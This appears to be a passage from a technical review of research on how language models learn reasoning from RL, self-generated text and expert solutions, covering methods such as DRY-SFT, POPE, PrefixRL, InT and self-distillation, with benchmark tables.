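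Results also depend on how thoroughly the experimenters checked for earlier successes. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to search documents learned to solve tasks beyond the base model's capabilities. The paper sorts questions by whether any of 16 attempts succeeded. Sixteen failures are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than the 128 failures on the robot puzzles, where ordinary RL had also failed.

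*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an emerging consensus that RL mainly improves a model's reliability on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That seems a fair reading of the experiments, but most used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so they don't establish a limit for AI in general. In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, and their developers have published little about how they trained them.

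### Training on unchecked output

Without a checker, repeated training on a model's own output can cause rare methods to disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose 1% of the texts in a collection use some unusual method. A model fits the collection perfectly and then writes 100 texts, which become the only training data for the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses the method, in which case neither the next model nor any model trained only on its output will learn it. Over many generations, more rare methods are lost this way.

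*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) summarises the two best-known findings. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that recursive training can cut off the rare parts of a model's distribution. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that training can avoid collapse if synthetic text accumulates alongside the original data instead of replacing it. If data accumulated in the example, the original texts with the unusual method would stay in every later training set. Their share would shrink as synthetic text was added, but it would never reach zero.

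A checker removes errors but doesn't prevent this narrowing, since a common correct method can still crowd out a rare one. Fithian and colleagues try to reverse the process with a method they call DRY-SFT:

1. The model solves a problem.
2. It then sees the problem and its earlier solutions, with a request for a different one, until it has written five.
3. SFT trains the model to write each of the five from the problem alone.

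Nobody checks whether the solutions are correct. Most are off-policy, since the model wrote them with its earlier solutions in the prompt. The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three sets of programming problems and compared it with SFT on five solutions the model had written independently.

| Score in % | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, before and after DRY-SFT | 75.7 → 73.5 | 66.5 → 64.8 | 35.7 → 29.3 |
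| Pass@100, before and after DRY-SFT | 85.1 → 96.0 | 74.9 → 87.4 | 50.7 → 63.2 |
| Change in pass@100 with independent solutions | +0.7 | +1.8 | −3.4 |

Single attempts became slightly less reliable, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rose by 11 to 13 percentage points. That chance rose about as much on problems left out of training. The model solved 244 of the 600 problems that it had previously failed in all of 200 attempts, and no longer solved 37 that it had solved before. The successful programs also varied more in structure, and raising the randomness of sampling did not increase this variety as much.

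These results weaken the case for treating pass@k as the limit of what a model can do. The model began solving problems it had failed 200 times, without any new solutions from outside. Asking for something different apparently led it to approaches it would rarely try when given only the problem.

DRY-SFT may depend on a model that is already usually right. In one test on HumanEval+, 79% of first solutions were correct, and even the twentieth in a row was correct 62% of the time. On DS-1000, where the model usually fails, pass@1 fell furthest. DRY-SFT did little for models whose solutions were already varied. Fithian and colleagues tried it only on programming and for one round, so they can't say whether it would remain stable if repeated.

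### What outside text adds

SFT can teach a model things that would take too long to find by sampling. Suppose a solution depends on a token with a probability of one in a million. RL can't reinforce that token until the model samples it, but SFT on a text that contains it raises its score at almost full strength the first time. Thinking Machines describe SFT as adding "support for new tokens", after which on-policy distillation can be used to select among the answers the model has begun to produce.

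Qwen3-8B-Base reached 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 solutions by QwQ-32B. Its score rose quickly over the first 50,000 to 100,000 problems, then with the logarithm of the number of problems. Thinking Machines estimates that the next ten points would take about five times as much data. At that rate, each doubling adds only about four points. Training on 800,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 brought two older models to similar scores, 55.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 69.7% for Qwen2.5-14B.

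Training on a stronger model's solutions also seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one with RL and the other on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The second beat the original model at every $k$, whereas RL helped only at small $k$. Singh and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in 2023, when PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own. They thought this was probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

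Outside text and self-generated text can also work in sequence. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled all of its models' training data, from pretraining onwards. Adding a stage of further training between pretraining and RL gave results 10.8% better than RL alone on the hardest unfamiliar tasks, with the same total computation. The theoretical paper *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a consistent result, that in many cases RL can succeed only if the base model already gives reasonable probability to the answers it needs to learn.

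The large gains from outside text came from training on hundreds of thousands of solutions, with each set written by a single model. Most of the models that gained were base models that had little skill in long reasoning to lose. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already had that skill, and it got worse at contest mathematics after training on 256 solutions from mixed sources. That may be enough text to disrupt how a model works through problems but too little to teach it another way.

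## Does the harm come from improbable text or from an unfamiliar way of reasoning?

Training on a few hundred expert solutions could disrupt a model's reasoning in two ways. The text may be so improbable to the model that fitting it changes the network too much, as the third view holds. Or the text may teach the model a style of reasoning that it is bad at using. Style here means habits such as how the model splits up a problem, when it checks a result and what notation it uses.

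Unfamiliar reasoning is usually improbable too, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart, but they lead to different predictions. If improbability causes the harm, a text's perplexity under the starting model should predict the damage, whatever makes the text improbable. Odd wording should matter little if the cause is unfamiliar reasoning, as long as the model keeps its own way of reasoning.

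### How well perplexity predicts the result

In *InT*, Yang and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with text from several sources and measured how probable each was under the untrained model. From most to least probable, the sources were:

1. the model's own failed attempts up to the first error, followed by one short correction;
2. the model's rewrites of whole failed attempts, made with a reference solution in view;
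3. solutions by DeepSeek-R1;
4. the reference solutions, by humans or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Pass@k after SFT closely followed the same order, on both training and new problems. The researchers note that the relationship need not be causal. The sources also differ in how much of the model's own working they keep. A correction is typically under 200 tokens, while the model's full attempts average nearly 7,000, so the most probable text was also the text that changed the model's style least.

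A larger comparison gives perplexity less support. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models solve 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on each set of solutions. The rank correlation between the students' scores and average surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity, averaged 0.49 in absolute value, ranging from 0.24 for Qwen3-14B to 0.70 for Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows six of the teachers with Qwen2.5-7B as the student.

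| Author of the solutions | Average surprisal | Student's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 |

The least probable text gave the worst result, but the most probable text did not give the best. In another test, choosing the most probable of 33 solutions to each problem, rather than choosing at random, changed the five students' scores by between −0.6 and +3.2 points.

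The average rank of the tokens divided by their average surprisal predicted the scores much better, with a correlation of 0.86. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. If the model ranks it second, the ratio is 0.43, and if the model ranks it sixtieth, the ratio is 13. A low ratio marks text that the model would not usually write but whose tokens still rank among its top choices. Yuming Yang and colleagues have no theory of why the ratio works, but its success suggests that improbable text can still suit a model.

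The length of training also matters. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, collected answers by two larger models to the same 12,000 mathematics problems. For each student model, they built one training set from the most probable answer to each problem and another from the least probable. After one epoch, students trained on the probable answers did better on nearly every test. After five epochs, this was still mostly true for students with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, but the improbable answers gave better scores on six of ten tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and nine of ten for Qwen3-8B.

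Many of these differences were small, and each score is the best of 20 checkpoints. The comparison also doesn't show whether training on either set improved the model. Still, if improbable text were harmful in itself, more passes through it should widen the gap rather than reverse it.

### Why perplexity is a crude measure of familiarity

Ren and Liu argued in 2024 that models learn better from low-perplexity text, but they later found cases where this rule fails. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) explains that perplexity depends on exact wording. An answer can make the same points as the model would, in the same order, and still have high perplexity because the words differ.

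Perplexity can also be misleadingly low. Step-by-step or repetitive answers are easy to predict once they are under way, even if the model would rarely begin such an answer. Ren and colleagues propose that the familiarity of an answer $\hat y$ is better defined as its average similarity to the answers the model would give:

$$F(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[s(y, \hat y)\big]$$

Here $s$ measures similarity in meaning. If $s$ is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else, $F$ is the probability of $\hat y$, so perplexity is the strictest version of this measure.

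They use self-aligned perplexity as a practical substitute. They have the model answer a different question in its own way, put that answer into the prompt as an example of style, and then compute the perplexity of the candidate answer. A candidate whose style differs from the example becomes less probable. The table gives two cases where the two measures disagree.

| Model and task | Training answers | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Self-aligned perplexity |
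|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | step by step | 62.7 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| | Claude's direct answers | 59.2 | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Llama 3, MATH | step by step | 56.0 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| | Claude's direct answers | 49.5 | 1.84 | 2.02 |

In both cases, plain perplexity favours the answers the model learned less from. But Ren and colleagues chose these examples to show this, and the overall benefit of self-aligned perplexity was small. Using it to choose answers gave an average accuracy of 64.2% across all their tasks, compared with 63.0% averaged over all the ways of producing answers and about 63.5% for always using Claude's direct answers.

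### Chat answers that lowered mathematics scores

In 2026, researchers tested several explanations against one another by running SFT on everyday chat. They used LoRA to train various models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a collection of general requests, and then tested the trained models on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The models mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge questions, but some became much worse at mathematics, especially harder problems. Removing the few mathematical requests from Alpaca made no difference.

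Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both stronger models, so imitating weaker models can't be the only cause of the decline.

Perplexity correlated only weakly with the size of the loss. Lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama-3.1-8B had higher perplexity than its chat answers, yet training on them did much less harm. This is good evidence against perplexity as a predictor, but weaker evidence against improbability in a broader sense. A model that picks at random from 900 numbers and writes each as one token produces lists with a perplexity of 900. The measure that Zhang and colleagues use corrects for entropy, so by that measure such a list is not unusual for the model. A stricter test would use text that is less probable under the model than what it would write itself.

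Training on pirate talk comes closer to that. The researchers asked models to answer the chat requests in a pirate's voice, then trained them to give the same answers to the requests without the pirate instruction. A model rarely talks like a pirate unprompted, so many of the words must have been improbable. The training did little or no harm, except to instruction following. Only the voice was unfamiliar, because each model had produced the content of its answers and the order in which it appeared. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that Mistral-7B learned less mathematics from unfamiliar paraphrases, but those paraphrases were the material it was learning the mathematics from.

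Several further results led the researchers to blame reasoning style:

- They trained models on a mixture of their own answers and a teacher's, with a different label in the prompt for each. With LoRA, mathematics scores fell only under the teacher's label, so the training had not simply added noise to the whole network.
- They started a damaged Qwen model's solutions with a few words from the undamaged version. Its scores improved faster than those of Llama models given the same openings.
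- They trained two Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched off and tested them with it switched on. These models lost less, presumably because training had never touched the reasoning itself.

The researchers acknowledge that no single result settles the question. The labels, for instance, separate familiar from unfamiliar text as well as one style from another. The pirate result is harder to explain by improbability alone.

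### An ability that was hidden, not erased

The researchers also took models that had got worse after training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and briefly trained them on chat answers the models themselves had written before that training. This usually restored most of their mathematical performance. A small set of ordinary chat answers can't teach a model to solve olympiad problems, so the ability must have survived in the network. Thinking Machines similarly used general chat prompts to restore Qwen3-8B's instruction following.

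Fast recovery doesn't show whether improbable text or an unfamiliar way of reasoning had hidden the ability. Training on a model's earlier answers restores its style but also moves its probabilities back towards where they began, so we would expect some recovery under either explanation.

RL on olympiad problems did not restore the lost ability consistently, though the researchers think better settings might have helped. This is somewhat surprising if the model could still easily produce its old style of reasoning, because RL should then have sampled that style and reinforced it when it worked. Perhaps the model used the old style too rarely for RL to reinforce it. When the researchers gave a damaged Qwen3-30B up to 64 attempts at each problem, the gap to the undamaged model narrowed but did not close. In *InT*, too, Qwen3-4B-Instruct remained below its original average on new problems after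 SFT on reference solutions followed by 400 steps of RL.

When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models recovered fully, but Llama-3.3-70B did not recover fully. The damage in these experiments also came from training on chat answers, and repeated training on expert solutions to hard problems might cause damage that is harder to reverse.

### Whether a human author matters

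Training on text written by another model can also make a model worse, and the effect can depend heavily on which model wrote it. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), from Motif Technologies, describes the training of a 12.7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 51.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, before the developers added synthetic reasoning to its training data. Adding reasoning written by Seed-OSS-36B raised the score to 63.7%, while adding reasoning written by GPT-OSS-120B lowered it to 33.9%. Motif Technologies suspect that the level of detail and structure of GPT-OSS's reasoning didn't suit their model, but they report no test of this.

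GPT-OSS-120B also taught mathematics poorly in the comparison of 11 teachers. It scored 88.3% on the tests, ahead of QwQ-32B at 85.2%, yet all five students scored 10 to 13 points lower after training on its solutions than after training on QwQ-32B's.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, found a way to keep GPT-OSS-120B's ideas without its manner of writing. Their student was Qwen3-8B, a thinking model. GPT-OSS tends to open with a phrase like "We need to solve a problem", while Qwen3-8B prefers "Okay, let's see". In their method, TESSY, the two models write each solution in turns:

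1. The student writes up to 20 tokens. A small classifier keeps the connecting phrases and cuts the text where problem-solving begins.
2. The teacher continues with the problem-solving, and another classifier cuts its text where connecting phrases begin.
3. The models alternate until the reasoning is complete.
4. The student writes the final answer.

The researchers compared this with other ways of dividing the work, using 80,000 training examples in each case.

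| Training text for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-V5 (%) | OJBench, harder programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| Teacher writes everything | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Teacher reasons, student answers | 47.9 | 12.5 |
| Student reasons, teacher answers | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| Student writes everything after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 25.4 |

When the student, Qwen3-8B, wrote the final answer, letting it also write the connecting phrases raised the LiveCodeBench score from 47.9% to 62.9%. GPT-OSS's ideas were therefore useful to Qwen3-8B, and something about how they were presented had caused the harm. But phrases the student writes are also more probable under the student, so TESSY changed both style and probability.

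Two other rows fit neither explanation well. Text that the student wrote after seeing the teacher's answer should be both probable and in a familiar style, yet it lowered the scores. Invented justifications may be the cause. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) likewise found that self-written training text had the lowest perplexity of the sets it compared, but recommends choosing learnable solutions from a stronger teacher instead.

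The other puzzling row is the one where the student did all the reasoning and the teacher wrote only the final answer. This hurt performance on LiveCodeBench the most, whereas the Qwen3 models in the chat experiments lost less when their reasoning was left alone. The results may differ because in programming the final answer contains the program itself.

A teacher's style may suit a large student model but not a small one. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models on either long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview or short ones by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Models with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from the short solutions, and larger models learned more from the long ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 34.2% with short solutions and 27.0% with long ones, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.3% and 73.0%.

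Li and colleagues found that the tokens whose ranking changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". These words may only accompany the reasoning habits that matter.

The best evidence on human authorship comes from *Shape of Thought* by Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025). They trained small base models on either the human solutions to MATH problems or solutions by Gemma-2-27B. They sorted Gemma's solutions by whether the final answer was right, and also had Gemma write deliberately flawed solutions with made-up formulas and false lemmas. The starting loss in the table is the text's average surprisal at the beginning of training.

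| Training text for Gemma-2-2B | Starting loss | MATH score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 0.86 | 17 |
| Machine solutions, right answers | 0.57 | 23 |
| Machine solutions, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19 |
| Machine solutions, deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 8 |

Training on machine solutions with wrong answers improved the model slightly more than training on correct human ones. On school arithmetic the gap was wider, at 40% against 29%. Many of the solutions with wrong answers were mostly sound. Chandra and colleagues checked ten of them by hand and found only minor mistakes in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed.

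Probable text can also do harm, since low perplexity doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The deliberately flawed solutions had almost the same starting loss as the good machine solutions, but training on them lowered the model's score from 12% to 8%.

Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no detail. Average perplexity fell only slightly, from 4.00 to 3.87. Yet Gemma-2-2B's score rose from 17% to 20%, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with the larger model's own correct solutions. The mathematics in the human solutions was evidently useful for training once a model had reworded it.

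Such a small change in average perplexity seems unlikely to explain a seven-point gain, although a few very improbable tokens could have been removed without changing the average much. The models were also base models learning a skill rather than thinking models losing one.

Text by human experts was comparatively poor training data outside mathematics too. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to summarise court opinions. The models did better after training on summaries by Qwen3-14B than on summaries by GPT-5-mini or by experts, and ranking the three sources by perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by results. Training on the experts' summaries did the most damage to the 8-billion-parameter model, which was already good at the task.

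Human authorship therefore probably matters only because of the kind of text people tend to write. A person's solution can combine unfamiliar wording, unfamiliar working habits and missing steps, but a machine's solution can have any of these problems too.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments varied reasoning style while holding improbability fixed. An experiment that did could use a thinking model and problems it can already solve, so that missing knowledge doesn't affect the results. Researchers would prepare three sets of complete, correct solutions. The first would keep the model's own reasoning but put it in odd words, as with the pirate. The second would follow a different model's way of reasoning, with versions chosen to match the first set's perplexity. The third would follow that same unfamiliar way of reasoning in more familiar words,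 to bring its perplexity close to that of the model's own text.

| Training text | If improbability does the harm | If unfamiliar reasoning does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning, odd wording | large loss | little loss |
| Foreign reasoning, equally improbable | large loss | large loss |
| Foreign reasoning, familiar wording | little loss | large loss |

The first two sets should have similar numbers of extremely improbable tokens and similar surprisal after correcting for entropy, as well as matching average perplexity. All three should have similar lengths.

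*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general ability. Both explanations predict this, since a lower rate changes both the model's probabilities and its habits less. At a very low rate all three sets might look harmless, so the comparison should cover several rates and check how much of each text the model has learned.

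The hardest part would be changing the words without changing the reasoning. Rewriting a solution in a strange voice may drop a check or merge two steps, so someone would have to read enough of the rewrites to see whether this had happened. Adding a fourth set of human expert solutions, matched in the same way, would then show whether these solutions do more harm than their wording and working habits explain.

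## Can a model learn from a solution it could not have written?

An expert solution to a problem that a model has never solved contains a route to the answer that the model lacks. SFT is meant to teach the model that route by training it to reproduce the expert's text, but this often makes capable models worse. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead put some or all of the solution in the model's context, let the model write with that help, and train on what it wrote.

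Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, argue that a good training text has two properties. It is probable under the current model, and it makes the correct answer more probable. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two attempts at question $q$, and $a^\star$ is the correct answer, then $c_1$ is the better text to train on when

$$\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid q, c_1) > \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid q, c_2)$$

Expert solutions usually help a model reach the correct answer, but the model is unlikely to have written them itself. Its own failed attempts are text it would write, but they don't help it reach the answer. An attempt that the model writes with help can have both properties. In ExPO, the model is given only the final answer and has to explain it.

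In all these methods, the model practises with help in its prompt but must later work without it, which *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) calls the off-context problem. The methods succeed only if what the model learns with help carries over to prompts without it.

### Starting from the expert's opening

The simplest kind of help is the beginning of the solution. In the method that Qu and colleagues call POPE, training has four steps:

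1. Collect problems that the model failed in 128 attempts each, with an expert solution to each one.
2. Cut each solution at several evenly spaced points, and have the model continue from each cut.
3. Keep the shortest opening from which the model reaches the correct answer at least once. If no opening works, keep a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
4. Run RL on an equal mixture of the problems with their openings and the same problems without them.

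The model is prompted to study an expert's partial solution and continue from where it ends. RL rewards only the continuation, so the model is never trained to write the expert's words.

Openings can raise the success rate a great deal. In *Off-Context GRPO*, a model's average success on hard MATH problems went from 9.1% with no opening to 79.0% with the longest one. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) works out when such help is worth its compute. Suppose an unaided rollout succeeds with probability $p$ and an aided one with probability $s$. With $K$ unaided and $K_g$ aided rollouts, the chance of at least one success is

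$$1 - (1-p)^K (1-s)^{K_g}$$

This is higher than the chance from the same number of unaided rollouts exactly when $s$ exceeds $p$. If $p$ is 1% and $s$ is 20%, then 16 unaided rollouts include a success 15% of the time, while eight of each kind include one 85% of the time.

Qu and colleagues tested POPE on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the same 256 hard problems on which SFT had done badly. They also added easier problems, since developers normally train on a mixture. Every score below is for problems given without openings.

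| Training problems | Hard problems, RL alone (pass@1 / pass@16, %) | Hard problems, POPE (pass@1 / pass@16, %) | HMMT 2025, RL alone / POPE (pass@1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 15.5 / 42.5 | 31.0 / 37.8 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 14.3 / 38.9 | 37.2 / 38.1 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 14.0 / 36.4 | 37.0 / 40.5 |

With hard problems only, the openings added two points to pass@1 and almost ten to pass@16. The model could solve about 25 more problems when given 16 attempts. Scores on new problems rose too, so it had learned more than the answers to the training set.

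Openings helped more when the training set also included easy problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of RL to keep improving a model on problems where it already earns reward while progress on other problems stalls. In a small test with one hard problem and one unrelated easy one, the model learned the hard problem more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. Openings reduce the interference because the model starts earning reward on the hard problems too.

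Qu and colleagues also tried to make the model explore more without outside help. They rewarded high entropy, allowed rare successes to cause larger updates, and rewarded success within a group of attempts. None of these methods made more of the hard problems solvable, and the first two made entropy grow out of control.

### Why practice with an opening carries over

Suppose the expert's solution to a geometry problem begins by reflecting a point in a line. The model would rarely try this, but it can finish the proof once the reflection is in its prompt. RL then makes it better at finishing. When the prompt contains only the problem, the model still has to think of the reflection, so it isn't obvious why this training should help.

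Qu and colleagues' explanation relies on how models write long reasoning. A model continuing from an opening often goes back over it, restating steps, checking them and trying alternatives. It therefore also practises from points close to the bare problem, some of which it could reach without the opening. When it later reaches one of those points by itself, it has already learned a good way to continue.

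To test this, they changed the prompt so that the model had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of the opening. The model then solved more problems than before when it had the opening, but fewer when it didn't. In one example, its unaided solution no longer resembled what it had written with the opening. This supports their account, but the instruction may also have hurt unaided attempts by discouraging the model from checking its work.

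Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found that training only on problems with openings can also improve accuracy on problems without them, which they call back-generalization. Accuracy improved first for openings of about the trained length, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems with no opening. When the training openings were very long, accuracy on problems with no opening took much longer to improve, but the gain was measurable after 800 steps.

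They doubt that rejoining a known path explains all of this. In one run, they tracked how often a keyword that marked a particular strategy appeared. Its frequency in aided attempts rose and fell with its frequency in unaided ones, though over 90% of the prompts with openings didn't contain it. They conclude that the same internal features drive both kinds of attempt, so a change to one changes the other. The two explanations are compatible, and Amrith Setlur worked on both papers.

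The model also doesn't have to adopt the method in the opening. For another problem, more than half the openings referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in about 90% of its aided attempts. During RL it used that theorem less and less and turned to a theorem of Dirichlet's, which it had initially used less than 2% of the time. An opening can apparently be useful just because it leads to some successes, after which RL can find a better method.

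In a further experiment, the prompt also included a different problem with its full solution. When the same strategy could solve both problems, RL raised pass@4 to 63% on the training problem and to 60% on the one in the prompt, which the model had never trained to solve. RL on the training problem alone reached only 18%. Unrelated problems gave no such benefit. The experiment used only three problems, so it can't establish how common this effect is.

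### Openings from the model itself and from weaker models

Setlur and colleagues' method, PrefixRL, mostly uses solutions that the model wrote, not expert ones. They chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on long reasoning had failed to solve in 512 attempts, then kept sampling from the model until they had one correct solution to each. They took three openings from each solution, each containing 40% to 80% of it, and ran RL on the problems with and without these openings.

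Pass@1 on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%, and on HMMT 2025 from 29.2% to 49.4%. PrefixRL scored over 10 points higher than both RL alone and methods that train directly on the same solutions. On the training problems, it used half the compute to reach the same accuracy as SFT followed by RL, even counting the compute spent searching for correct solutions.

Giving a model the opening of a solution can save it many attempts. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one sequence earns a reward. Random attempts succeed about once in a million tries. Given the first 19 steps, the model succeeds half the time and quickly learns the last one. It can then learn the 19th step from an opening of 18, and so on back to the start. Setlur and colleagues prove that in the worst case this method turns an exponential search into a manageable one.

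Their theory also suggests that rarity alone need not be a serious obstacle. If the openings come from solutions that the model finds once in $R$ attempts, the number of updates in their bound grows only with $\log R$, so learning from a solution found once in a million attempts would take about twice as many updates as learning from one found once in a thousand. But the theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights can reproduce the solutions. This is plausible for text the model wrote but less certain for an expert's, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that POPE may violate the assumption. PrefixRL did work about as well when Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the openings for Llama, so the openings can at least come from a different kind of model.

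Openings can help even when they contain little of value. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH problems, adding an opening written by a smaller model to a fifth of the prompts. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge 200 openings from each source, and it rated most of those by the small Gemma and Llama models as giving no real guidance or pointing in a wrong direction.

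| Average over six mathematics tests (%) | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 | 72.2 |
| RL alone | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| RL with openings by Gemma-2-2B | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| RL with openings by Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.9 | 67.2 |
| RL with openings by Qwen2.5-7B itself | 38.1 | 68.8 |

The Qwen models wrote better openings than Gemma did, but Qwen's openings helped less. Shen and colleagues infer that openings help by being unfamiliar, which forces the model away from its usual approach and keeps its attempts varied during RL.

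Pass@128 still ended below the untrained model's, so the Gemma openings limited the loss of range but did not let the model solve more problems than before. The effect also depended on how many prompts had openings. With openings on half the prompts instead of a fifth, pass@128 was 67.9%, almost the same as with RL alone. Even so, the finding makes POPE harder to interpret, because some of its benefit may come from disruption and not from the expert's ideas. Running POPE with equally unfamiliar but useless openings would separate the two effects.

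### Correcting one step

Showing a model the opening of an expert solution can't directly help with a mistake that comes late. Yang and colleagues found that more than 60% of the first errors in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's failed attempts came after the 50th step. Their method, InT, lets the model write its own opening and uses the expert solution to correct its errors.

The model receives the problem, one of its failed attempts and the expert solution. It compares the attempt with the solution step by step and lists the steps that seem wrong. It then writes a replacement for the first of these, since later errors often follow from it. The researchers discard any replacement that gives away the final answer. Like RL, the method relies on checking being easier than writing.

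To check whether the corrections were useful, Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and sampled 32 continuations per problem from various starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Correct continuations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10 |
| Failed attempt, up to the error | 31 | 0.07 |
| Failed attempt, including the error | 29 | 0.07 |
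| Up to the error, plus a correction made without the expert solution | 47 | 0.17 |
| Up to the error, plus a correction made with it | 80 | 1.56 |
| The same, with a 30-billion-parameter model writing the correction | 101 | 2.87 |

Replacing the wrong step raised the success rate from 0.07% to 1.56%, about 16 times the 0.10% from starting afresh. Without the expert solution, the model improved its work only a little by rereading it. So unlike Gemma's openings, these corrections helped mostly because of the expert content they contained.

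Corrections and openings together can also help more than either does alone. The model had failed 176 problems in 16 attempts each, even with an opening. It solved 11 of them in further attempts with an opening, 18 with corrections, and 25 with both.

Yang and colleagues then ran SFT on the model's attempt up to the error, followed by the correction. They left out the ending, although they had correct endings available. When they included it, the number of problems the model could solve after SFT fell from 202 to 111 out of 235. They attribute this to the model copying one particular ending, which leaves it fewer alternatives to explore in RL. That may not fully explain the drop, because the average success rate also fell, from 7.7% to 2.3%, before RL had begun. Without the initial attempt, the model solved only 162 problems, presumably because it began differently and made errors that the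 correction didn't address.

After SFT on corrections to 1,076 problems and 400 steps of RL, the model averaged 34.9% on the four tests described earlier, compared with 32.0% for RL alone and 21.2% for SFT on the expert solutions followed by RL. On IMO-AnswerBench it scored 25.6%, nearly 14 points above the untrained model, but RL alone gained 12 points. When the model instead rewrote entire failed attempts with the expert solution in view, the average was only 28.7%. A short correction seems to convey most of what is useful in the solution while leaving the rest of the model's reasoning unchanged.

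### Making the model its own teacher

Openings and corrections use the expert solution at one point in an attempt. Self-distillation uses it to score every token. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, run two copies of a model. The student sees only the problem $x$ and writes an answer $y$. The teacher also has an expert's demonstration $c$ in its prompt, with an instruction to give a response of its own. Training minimises

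$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\Big]$$

This is on-policy distillation with the reverse KL, except that the teacher's only advantage is the text in its context. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by using the forward KL at each token, still on text the student generated. They also slowly moved the teacher's weights toward the student's.

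The method rests on what they call the in-context assumption. In RL with a KL penalty, the best next policy $\pi^\star_{k+1}$ is the current one, $\pi_k$, reweighted towards answers with high reward. They assume that reading a demonstration changes the model's behaviour in about the same way:

$$\pi^\star_{k+1}(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

If so, the gap between the two copies can stand in for a reward:

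$$r(y, x, c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

No checker has to mark the answer, so the method also works where correctness is hard to test.

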